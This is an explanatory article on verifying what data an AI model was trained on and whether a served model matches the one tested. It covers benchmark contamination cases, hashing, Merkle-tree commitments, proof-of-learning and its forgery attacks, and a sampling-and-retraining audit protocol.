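# Verifying AI Training Data and Model Identity Together: Cryptographic Proofs, Audits and Their Limits

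## Why claims about AI models are hard to check

Researchers who work on verifying AI training data and model identity try to establish what data a developer trained a model on, and whether the model that answers users is the one that the developer or an outside tester examined. Developers routinely make claims about both in product announcements, contracts and documents for regulators, and outsiders mostly have to believe them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that such claims rest on trust and reputation, with customers and regulators assuming that a well-known company wouldn't lie. Verification researchers use cryptography, secure hardware and ordinary auditing to replace some of that trust with evidence that outsiders can check.

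A language model computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers called weights. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion of them, according to Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers process a huge body of text and other data in batches, adjusting the weights after each one so that the model's guesses on that batch would have been slightly better. Along the way, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. Later rounds of training, on much less data, turn a model that only continues text into one that holds a conversation. A developer can vary these rounds to make several quite different models from one base. The finished model is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading it which texts were used in training.

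### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a coding test from 2023. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if the change it writes passes hidden tests. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 problems, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. Scores on this set became standard in model announcements, but OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026.

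OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty grading. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name the problem never mentioned. The second is contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions had got into the training data. To check for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns per problem, seeking details they were unlikely to know unless they had seen the material. For some problems, all three reproduced the original human fix or the exact wording of the task, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID.

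This evidence is indirect. For two of the three models, OpenAI inferred a competitor's training data from conversations with the competitor's product. Even with its own models, the first signs of exposure came from behaviour. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not explicitly ask for. A recited answer is good evidence of exposure, but a model can also learn from a page that it cannot recite, so a failure to recite is poor evidence that the model never saw the page. OpenAI also could not tell from the questioning how much of the rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, came from skill and how much from memory.

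### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to compute a chess-style rating for each model. When Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick and attributed the figure to "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed it was the model Meta had released, but when they tried the released model, it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the arena answers.

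On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. In an accompanying statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

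In Meta's defence, it had labelled the entry experimental, and LMArena had no specific rule against customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. That defence looked weaker in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

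Arena has since tightened its policy. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. Arena also treats early scores as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes after the release. Those votes are a real check, but the written confirmation is still a promise, and somebody has to notice if a developer breaks it. Anyone could download Maverick's released weights and try them, but when a model never leaves its developer's servers, outsiders can compare its answers but not its weight files.

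### Four links

Between a developer's data and a customer's experience there are four points at which an outsider has to take somebody's word:

1. Data to weights: these weights came from this data.
2. Weights to served model: the model now answering runs on these weights.
3. Served model to test result: this model, set up in this way, earned this score.
4. Test result to real use: the score predicts how the model will do in actual work.

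Training data can distort a model's test results without anyone intending it. The coding-tool company Cursor disclosed in a footnote to its *Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally been included in that model's training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, but the company could not tell how large the advantage was. The public knows about the problem because Cursor chose to disclose it.

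Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and the security start-up Mithril Security, explain that the same code and data can yield different weights on each training run. If an outsider retrained a model on the developer's data and got different weights, the mismatch would therefore prove little. Choi and colleagues instead have the developer keep a training transcript, which records the run's data and their order, the settings, the random seed and the checkpoints. They coined the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that convinces an outsider which data produced a given set of weights.

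Most customers never hold the weights of the model they use. They send a question over the internet and get an answer back. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note that this tempts providers to answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for, and the customer may find the difference hard to spot. Aguirre and Millet describe a worse case, in which an auditor truthfully certifies one model and the developer then puts another into production. Both are failures of model identity, meaning that the weights in use are not the ones the developer vouched for. Even the right weights don't determine how a service behaves, because behaviour also depends on prompts, tools, filters, settings, routing and serving software. Arena, for instance, lets a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model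 receives before the visitor's question.

Test scores also depend on the tester's choices. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified on its own machines, using 484 of the 500 problems. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands, and changed the limits on how much text a model may use. These changes raised scores significantly, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records, without any change to the models' weights. The test itself may also be broken. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

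Even when a model's identity and its benchmark score have both been verified, a proof about its weights cannot show whether work that passes the benchmark's tests would be accepted in practice. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes much as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike human programmers. The newest model tested was also from 2025, so the exact gap between passing the tests and being accepted may well have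 changed.

Cryptography is most useful for checking claims about which data produced a model's weights and whether the served model uses those weights, because these claims concern particular files and computations. It can also help show that a given model produced a given score, but people who understand the test and the work have to judge whether the score means anything.

### Competition and secrecy

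The difficulty of checking claims about AI models matters mostly because developers can gain from false ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that AI labs promote new models with coding scores and that companies use the same scores to decide what to buy. Ganhotra wants a norm that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including checks for leaked problems and a second score on any cleaner subset. Without something like this, a developer that enters its most flattering variant wins customers, while one that reports a lower, honest score looks worse and cannot show that it was honest. Aguirre and Millet see a similar problem in accounts of training, where competitive pressure gives developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes it took to get a working product.

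Publishing the weights and training data would solve much of this, but developers have strong reasons not to. The weights are the product, and anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it. Competitors would also like to know which data a developer chose. That data may include things the developer would rather not discuss, such as another model's answers, which are used for training in a practice called distillation. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, reports that Elon Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok, in violation of OpenAI's terms. A developer in that position would want to hide this part of its data, which is the part a rival would most want to see.

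Choi and colleagues assume a dishonest developer who lies only when the lie will very probably go undetected. A check that catches most large lies could therefore deter them without being perfect. However, their methods require a verifier who may look at the data and the weights and whom the developer trusts to keep them secret. A regulator might qualify, but a competitor or a hostile government would not. Choi and colleagues also have in mind countries that build militarily significant AI and don't believe each other's statements about it. Such rivals need a way to check claims about the data and weights without receiving them.

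### The cryptographic tools

In cryptography, the prover makes a claim and must support it, and the verifier checks it. Here the prover is usually the developer, and the verifier could be a customer, an auditor, a rival company or a state.

Most of the tools build on the hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Going backwards from the hash to the file is impractical, and so, with a good hash function, is finding two files that share a hash. Take a file that holds a single sentence, and change one letter of it. The hash function HAVAL gives these results:

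```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog
b89c551cdfe2e06dbd4cea2be1bc7d557416c58ebb4d07cbc94e49f710c55be4

The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog
60983bb8c8f49ad3bea29899b78cd741f4c96e911bbc272e5550a4f195a4077e
```

A file of 400 billion weights behaves the same way: alter one weight, and a completely different hash comes out. (HAVAL serves only as an illustration. Researchers broke it in 2004, and current systems use stronger functions such as SHA-256.)

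A commitment is a short published value that fixes data or weights without revealing them. Balan and colleagues say it must be binding, so that the prover cannot later open it to reveal something different, and hiding, so that the value discloses nothing about the contents. If a developer publishes a commitment to its weights on the day of a test, anyone who later gets access to a weights file can check whether it is the same one. A plain hash is binding but hides poorly when the contents are easy to guess, because an outsider can hash guesses and compare the results, so commitment schemes add a secret random number. A developer can still commit to a false list of training data as easily as to a true one, because the commitment only prevents the developer from changing the list later.

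Training data contains many documents, and a verifier may care about only one. A Merkle tree lets the prover show that a single document belongs to the collection. The prover hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits to the whole collection. To prove that a document belongs to it, the prover supplies the document and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. This takes three neighbouring hashes for eight documents and about twenty for a million. The owner of a coding test wants to know whether the test is absent from the training data, but an ordinary Merkle tree offers no equally short proof of absence.

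A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it carried out a computation on secret inputs correctly, without revealing those inputs. Balan and colleagues set out three requirements: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), no prover can convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge). Many practical systems guarantee soundness only against provers with limited computing power. In provable inference, a developer might prove to a customer, without revealing the model's weights, that it knows a set of weights that match a published commitment and produce the answer the customer received to their question.

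Secure hardware offers another way to check these claims. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that is meant to prevent the machine's owner from seeing or interfering with a computation. It can also provide attestation, in which the hardware hashes the code and files it loads and signs the result with a key it holds. A verifier then compares the signed hashes with the ones it expects. Aguirre and Millet built their demonstration on a simpler device, the Trusted Platform Module, a security component on the motherboards of most servers. It hashes the firmware and critical system files as the machine starts up, then ties the data and code used in a training run to the resulting weights. Like a zero-knowledge proof, attestation relies on mathematics and a correct implementation of it, but the verifier must also trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody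 has tampered with the chip.

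## Stating the claim and committing to data and weights

Before a developer can prove anything about a model, it has to state a claim precisely enough that a verifier could catch it out. "We train on high-quality, responsibly sourced data" doesn't qualify, because nobody could say what would make it false. Most checkable claims about training data and model identity are of five types:

| Type | Example | What the developer has to show |
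|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | "We trained on this safety data" | The training run used these items |
| Exclusion | "We did not train on this test" | The test is nowhere in the declared data, and the run used no other data |
| Totals | "We trained on 140 billion tokens" | A correct count, with nothing left out |
| Date limit | "Our data stop at 1911" | The true date of every item, with nothing left out |
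| Identity | "This is the model the auditor examined" | The weights in use match the committed weights |

Inclusion claims are the easiest claims about training data to support. A developer that says it trained on certain safety examples can produce them and show that the run used them, and the verifier doesn't need to know what other data the run used.

Exclusion claims are much harder to verify. Suppose an auditor searches all ten million documents that a developer has declared and finds no trace of a coding test. The search would have given the same result if the run had also used an undeclared file containing the answers. Searching the declared data can't show that they are complete, so the verifier needs evidence that these data and no others produced the weights, for instance from rerunning parts of the training. Tests on the finished model can't provide that evidence. Akgül, Borg and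 colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, conclude from earlier research that such tests can't reliably show whether training used a particular record. They want developers to commit to their data beforehand instead.

A developer that claims to have used at least a certain total amount of data only has to produce that much, while one that claims to have used at most that amount has to show there was nothing more, which brings back the problem of completeness. The developer also has to specify what it is counting. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on a collection of about 54 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, but the run went through the collection 2.59 times, so the model read about 140 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight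 per token, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations for TypewriterLM's 7.24 billion weights. Counting the collection only once would give 2.3 × 10²¹.

An identity claim concerns a single set of weights, so completeness is not an issue. The difficulty is showing which weights a remote server is using.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

A date limit is an exclusion claim that also depends on dating the training data correctly. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his plan to "train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

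People would ask for proof of such a model's training data mainly if it succeeded, because physicists would then want to know whether the data included Einstein's work.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 is not enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models recalled past economic figures even when instructed to respect a historical cutoff. Researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish texts from before 1918 and lists several other families. One of these, ChronoGPT, has yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, so that people can test a forecasting method on past data using a model that wasn't trained on text revealing the outcomes.

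Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something like Hassabis's test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described to it physical effects that scientists of the time could observe. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting in Nature, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model mostly failed. Hla also gave it the elevator thought experiment, which became an important source of general relativity. Choosing that experiment takes hindsight, which enters through the prompt even if the training data are perfectly clean.

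Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are rarely completely free of later information. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. It describes models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction", but it also reports that an earlier, smaller version contained information about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-weight version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

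Levine and colleagues had filtered the collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Later text can get in when a library's catalogue misdates a document, or when a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. They also found that AI-based transcription software tends to insert modern facts into the text of scanned pages. When they then trained talkie to hold a conversation, they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers. After this grading, an earlier version wrote its answers as listicles. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the other side of talkie's practice conversations.

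Luo and colleagues were stricter. They removed library stamps, web addresses and similar modern additions. For conversation training, they accepted only answers made of words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They used Claude Opus to write the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then reviewed. TypewriterLM had still learned about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to library records, which may give only the year a journal began. Later volumes of any journal founded before the cutoff could therefore pass the date filter.

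Luo and colleagues also tried to measure the leakage by asking several versions of TypewriterLM about 1,168 events from after 1913. The highest-scoring version gave a fully correct answer for 0.1% of them. This is weak evidence against leakage, because the same version scored only 6.2% on events before the cutoff. It could have been trained on a good deal of later history and still failed these questions. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem as such models grow.

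Suppose, then, that somebody announces a 1911 model that has derived general relativity. To convince a sceptical physicist, its maker would have to prove that:

1. training began from random weights, and not from a model that had read later text;
2. every item dates from 1911 or earlier, down to the individual journal volume and footnote;
3. the declared data are complete, including any conversations, grades and transcriptions that other models supplied;
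4. this training run produced the weights that took the test;
5. the questions, prompts and tools did not give the answer away.

The maker would also have to define "up to 1911", since Einstein published a paper on how gravity bends light in that very year.

Cryptography can help with most of this list, but it can't determine a book's date. Someone who knows about old books has to examine the item, and a commitment guarantees that they are examining the one the maker declared. The maker of a 1911 model could also publish the whole collection, as Luo and colleagues did with theirs, because texts that old are mostly out of copyright. A commercial developer that wants to keep its data secret has to rely on the commitment.

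### Making the commitment

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from a model's training data to its individual answers. The steps below follow the early part of that chain and add some standard precautions that Sharif leaves out.

1. Fix the format. The developer decides what counts as one item and exactly how to store it, because the same sentence saved with a different kind of line break has a different hash. Whole documents suit an author who wants to know about a particular book. A verifier who will rerun part of the training needs the exact sequences of tokens that the model read. The developer can commit to both, together with the program that converts documents into sequences.

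2. Salt and hash each item. The salt is the secret random number that keeps outsiders from guessing an item's contents. Each item needs its own, so that revealing the salt for one document doesn't expose the others.

3. Build the Merkle tree from these hashes. The calculations for steps 2 and 3 look like this, where the vertical bar means "followed by":

```
leaf = SHA-256( 0x00 | salt | document )
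node = SHA-256( 0x01 | left hash | right hash )
```

4. Write a manifest and sign it. The manifest is a short file containing the root and whatever the developer claims about the data, such as the number of items, their sources and their licences. The developer signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

5. Get a timestamp from somebody else.

6. Do the same for the weights, and include the hash of the data manifest in the manifest for the weights.

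The different prefixes in step 3 prevent a dishonest developer from passing off a hash in the middle of the tree as a document. They come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Sharif uses the same kind of tree but doesn't salt the documents. The root alone reveals little about them, but to prove that a document belongs to the collection, the developer has to reveal the hash of the document next to it in the tree. Because that hash is unsalted, the verifier can use it to test guesses about the neighboring document.

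Each of Sharif's records contains a date that the signer fills in and could backdate. Sharif suggests using trusted timestamping services to prevent this. The developer sends the service only the hash of the manifest, and the service signs the hash together with the current time. The signature shows that the manifest existed by then, but not when the developer collected the data or trained the model. An exclusion claim is more convincing if the commitment is older than the test, since nobody can train on a test that doesn't exist yet.

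Timestamps alone don't stop a developer from timestamping several manifests and later producing whichever one suits it. To prevent this, the verifier can require the developer to post its commitment in a public log under the model's name, where anyone can see whether there is more than one.

At two bytes each, the 400 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick fill 800 gigabytes. Because large models take up so much space, Sharif hashes each layer separately and builds a Merkle tree over the layers, which also lets a verifier check one layer without the rest. Salting the hashes is useful even though weights are too numerous to guess, because many developers start from someone else's published model. If they leave a layer unchanged, its plain hash will match the public one.

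A hash also identifies a file more narrowly than most people identify a model. Providers often quantize a model before serving it, rounding its weights to fewer digits to save memory. The quantized model has a completely different hash and may behave differently. Sharif proposes a separate signed record for each quantized version, with the hashes of the original and new files and the size of the rounding errors in every layer. A verifier would reject a version with unusually large errors. An auditor who examined the full-precision model should still say so, because customers may be using a quantized version.

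### Proving that an item is present or absent

To prove that a document is in the collection, the developer hands over the document, its salt and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. A tree with *n* items has log₂ *n* levels, rounded up. A billion items need 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the 30 hashes total 960 bytes, and doubling the collection adds only one hash.

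Proving absence takes a tree with its leaves in order. Suppose that a collection has eight documents, that hashes are only two digits long, and that the developer has sorted the documents by hash:

```
position   1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
hash      04   11   27   38   52   66   79   93
```

A tester wants to know whether a test question is in the collection. The question's hash is 45, so it would have to sit between 38 and 52. The developer proves that 38 is at position 4 and 52 is at position 5. No position lies between them, so the question isn't in the collection. (If the question's hash were lower than 04 or higher than 93, the leaf at that end would be enough.) With a billion items, the developer needs two paths of 30 hashes each, or at most 1,920 bytes. It could prove the absence of all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with less than a megabyte.

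This only works if the developer sorted the tree. A dishonest developer could put the test question at position 8 and then truthfully show what is at positions 4 and 5. An auditor can rule this out by reading through all the hashes once, or the developer can prove in zero knowledge that they are in order. The training run also has to draw its data from this same tree, because otherwise the proof only shows that the question is absent from a list the developer never used.

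If the hashes are salted, a tester who doesn't know the salt can't work out where the question would belong in the sorted list. If the developer sorts by plain hashes instead, each proof of absence reveals the hashes of two real documents, and the tester can check guesses against them. A verifiable random function avoids this. It works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but the holder can prove to anyone that a result is correct. The developer uses it to compute the question's position, proves that the result is correct, and shows the two neighbouring entries. Without the key, the tester can't check guesses against those entries.

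A bigger problem is that a proof of absence covers only exact copies. The fix for a bug in SWE-bench Verified may also appear in later versions of the same file, in other people's copies of the project and in online discussions, any of which may have a different hash from the benchmark's own file. A developer could train on all of them and still give an honest, valid proof that none of the 500 problems is in its data.

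Hashing shorter items, such as every run of 13 consecutive tokens, helps a little because a tester could then ask about any run from the test. For a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, the size in Sharif's sample record, the tree would have about 1.2 trillion leaves and each path would need 41 hashes. The tester could find a copied passage inside a longer document this way, but would miss a paraphrase, a translation or a program with renamed variables. To find those, somebody has to run a program that compares meanings across the whole committed collection, and the developer has to prove the result. An agreed calculation like this is called an audit function. Even a good one may miss answers written by another model that had learned from the test.

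### Signing in practice

Companies already sign AI models, mostly because they worry that someone might tamper with a model between its publisher and its users. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, describes the practice in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The paper distinguishes between integrity claims (this model has this hash), provenance claims (this process made the model from these inputs) and property claims (such as a benchmark score). A named party signs each claim.

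CoSAI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). An OMS signature is a separate file that accompanies the model. It lists the model's files with their hashes and includes one signature over the whole list. OpenSSF says the list can include configuration files and datasets as well as weights. The user checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. CoSAI advises doing this right before loading the model, since somebody could alter the files after an earlier check. It also advises developers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change the model in between.

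Signing a model takes little effort. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, announced version 1.0 of its model-signing software in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The software has one command to sign a model and another to verify it. Sigstore uses short-lived certificates, so there is no long-lived key for an attacker to steal. According to OpenSSF, companies can also use ordinary keys. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the software, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too.

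These signatures cover only part of what a verifier of training data would want. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. The lowest ties a model file to its creator, the next adds links to the models it derives from, and the highest adds detailed records of how the developer made the model. When CoSAI approved the paper in September 2025, signed provenance records were still only planned for future versions of the OMS software. The paper is guidance that CoSAI published outside the OASIS standards track.

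Sharif's proposal is more ambitious but has less standing. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and posting it doesn't mean the IETF endorses it. Sharif hopes to put the proposal on the standards track, but the version dated 31 March 2026 expired on 2 October.

Sharif's sample record for training data also shows how little a hash and a signature can establish by themselves. Besides the Merkle root, the record includes the developer's own statements that it holds licences for all the data and that a search for poisoned documents, planted to corrupt the model, found none. The developer's signature shows who made these statements and that nobody has altered them since, but the hash does not show where a document came from or whether anyone had the right to use it.

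CoSAI accepts this limit. In its scheme, users decide which signers to trust and stop trusting anyone found to have signed something false. That seems reasonable for ordinary software, where people often discover malicious files eventually. It is less effective at deterring false claims about training data, because they may never be discovered.

A commitment also can't show that the developer used the data. A developer can pad the list with safety examples it never trained on, and every membership proof for them will be valid. It can also train on pirated books, commit to a collection of public-domain ones, and copy that collection's hash into the manifest for its weights. All the hashes will match, and only evidence about the training run could reveal the substitution.

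## Checking a training record by sampling and retraining

A verifier could expose a substituted dataset by repeating the whole training run on the declared data and comparing the final weights. Choi and colleagues rule this out as a routine check because a government would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The second run also wouldn't produce exactly the same weights, since different chips round their calculations differently. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by repeating only small parts of it.

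### Proof-of-learning

The idea began as a way to settle ownership disputes, because someone who steals a finished model has the final weights but not the ones from halfway through training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers save a checkpoint every *k* steps, along with the settings, a record of which data each step used, and signed hashes of those data. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because of rounding differences, it accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded weights. To save work, it repeats only the few largest updates in each pass through the data, because honest training mostly moves the weights in small steps and a forger probably has to make a jump somewhere.

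Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described a forgery that takes much less. It alters the data slightly so that invented checkpoints seem to follow from one another. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all seven members of Jia's original team, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a verifier could defeat this attack by repeating shorter stretches of training. They then devised attacks that took less computation and worked under many more settings. A forger can exploit the margin of error that the verifier allows for rounding, and one who knows that the verifier checks the largest updates can control which updates those are. Fang and colleagues concluded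 that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how deep learning behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robust proof-of-learning as unsolved.

Some later schemes only try to discourage forgery. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) aims to make cheating unprofitable, and *PoLO* (2025) hides a chain of linked watermarks in the weights during training, so that a forgery costs 1.1 to 4 times as much as an honest proof. That cost may deter a thief, who could train a model for the same money. It is less likely to deter a developer that wants to hide its training data, because that developer has already paid for one training run and may be willing to pay for another.

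### A stricter goal

Choi and colleagues therefore want a proof of training data to withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computing power, however much the forger is willing to spend. Their definition has two parts:

```
P(verifier accepts an honest transcript)  ≥  1 − δ1
P(verifier rejects a false transcript)    ≥  1 − δ2
```

Both δ1 and δ2 must be far below one half, which in practice means meeting two conditions, faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that didn't come from training on the declared data. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find a second dataset on which honest training would have produced the same final weights.

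Uniqueness is needed because a developer could otherwise claim that the finished model's weights were its random starting weights. It could then report a little harmless training, and every step would pass verification. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses a subtler version, in which a developer replaces some data points in a training log with others that produce almost the same updates.

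In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that developers keep a training transcript and that verifiers rerun segments of it, where a segment is the training between two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues build their protocol on this work. They don't prove that the protocol meets their own definition, but offer it as a set of practical tests that other researchers should try to break.

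### How the protocol works

**The seed.** The developer hashes every item of training data, joins the hashes, adds a random number *r* of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

```
seed = H( H(d1) | H(d2) | ... | H(da) | r )
```

The number *r* lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer keeps the last items in this order for validation and does not train on them.

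If the developer changes one comma in one document, the starting weights change and so does the entire order of the training data. This blocks forgeries that depend on specially designed data. To design a document that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it, but those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the document.

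**The memorization score.** The verifier still has to check that the run really followed this order. Choi and colleagues found that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. They measure it using the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text:

```
M(d, W)   =  average loss on validation data − loss on document d
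ΔM(d, i)  =  M(d, Wi) − M(d, Wi−1)
```

Here *W*i is the checkpoint at the end of segment *i*. Suppose that during segment 7 the average validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.15, while the loss on one document falls from 3.22 to 3.05. The document's memorization score rises from −0.02 to 0.10, so ΔM is 0.12. This means the model improved more on this document than it did, on average, on the validation text, which it had never read.

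To test the order, the verifier samples documents that the model supposedly read in segment 7 and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for all training documents. If the declared order is false, about half should be above the median. If 70 out of 100 are, the probability of a result at least this high by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

**The bound on omitted data.** A developer might also have skipped some of the documents it declared. The verifier finds the value of ΔM that separates the lowest 10% of validation documents from the rest, and then counts how many of the segment's documents fall below it. Skipped documents should behave like validation documents, since the model read neither. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, then at least κ × 10% of its documents should fall below the line, which gives:

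```
κ  ≤  λ  =  (share of segment documents below the line)
            / (share of validation documents below the line)
```

If only 0.5% of the segment's documents are below the line, the developer skipped at most about 5% of the segment. A high λ is a good reason to retrain the segment, but it doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything.

**Retraining.** The verifier starts from checkpoint *W*i−1, trains on the declared data, and gets its own version of the next checkpoint, *V*i. It then compares the gap between the two versions with the distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

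```
error = |Vi − Wi|  /  average( |Vi − Wi−1| , |Wi − Wi−1| )
```

The error has to be below a tolerance ε, which the verifier can set by retraining an honest segment several times and measuring how much the results vary. A stricter tolerance makes forgeries easier to catch but leads to more false accusations.

The whole audit goes like this:

1. Check that the transcript ends in the model in question.
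2. Hash the data, derive the seed, and check the starting weights and the order.
3. In every segment, sample about 1% of the data to test the order and calculate the bound on omitted data.
4. Check that the validation loss changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, and that the weights moved about as far in each segment as in its neighbours.
5. List every suspicious segment for retraining, and add some at random.
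6. Retrain the listed segments and compare the results with the recorded checkpoints.

### The experiments

Choi and colleagues tested these methods mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. They also used three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because Pythia's developers had published the exact order of the training data. They then simulated four kinds of cheating:

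| Attack | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, whose earlier data stay hidden | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Interpolation | Disguises the jump by inventing checkpoints in between | The invented checkpoints had not memorized their data |
| Data addition | Trains on extra data without declaring them | A spike in the weight changes, then retraining |
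| Data subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | The bound on omitted data |

In the interpolation experiment, the simulated forger spaced the fake checkpoints so that the validation loss looked normal. The memorization test still detected them using only 1% of the data.

To test data subtraction, Choi and colleagues skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, and the bound distinguished even the 5% case from honest training. The bound was not tight for the smallest Pythia model, but it worked for the larger ones. Memorization became clearer as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that most need auditing are far larger than these. It weakened towards the end of training, when each update changes the weights less.

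Data addition was the hardest to detect. Choi and colleagues enlarged a single segment by 50% with more web text, or by 5% with computer code. The memorization test missed both additions because the verifier can't test for memory of documents it doesn't know about. Retraining revealed them, since the recorded weights were further from the verifier's result than rounding could explain. On the smallest Pythia model, retraining detected an addition of one thirty-second of a segment, or about 3%.

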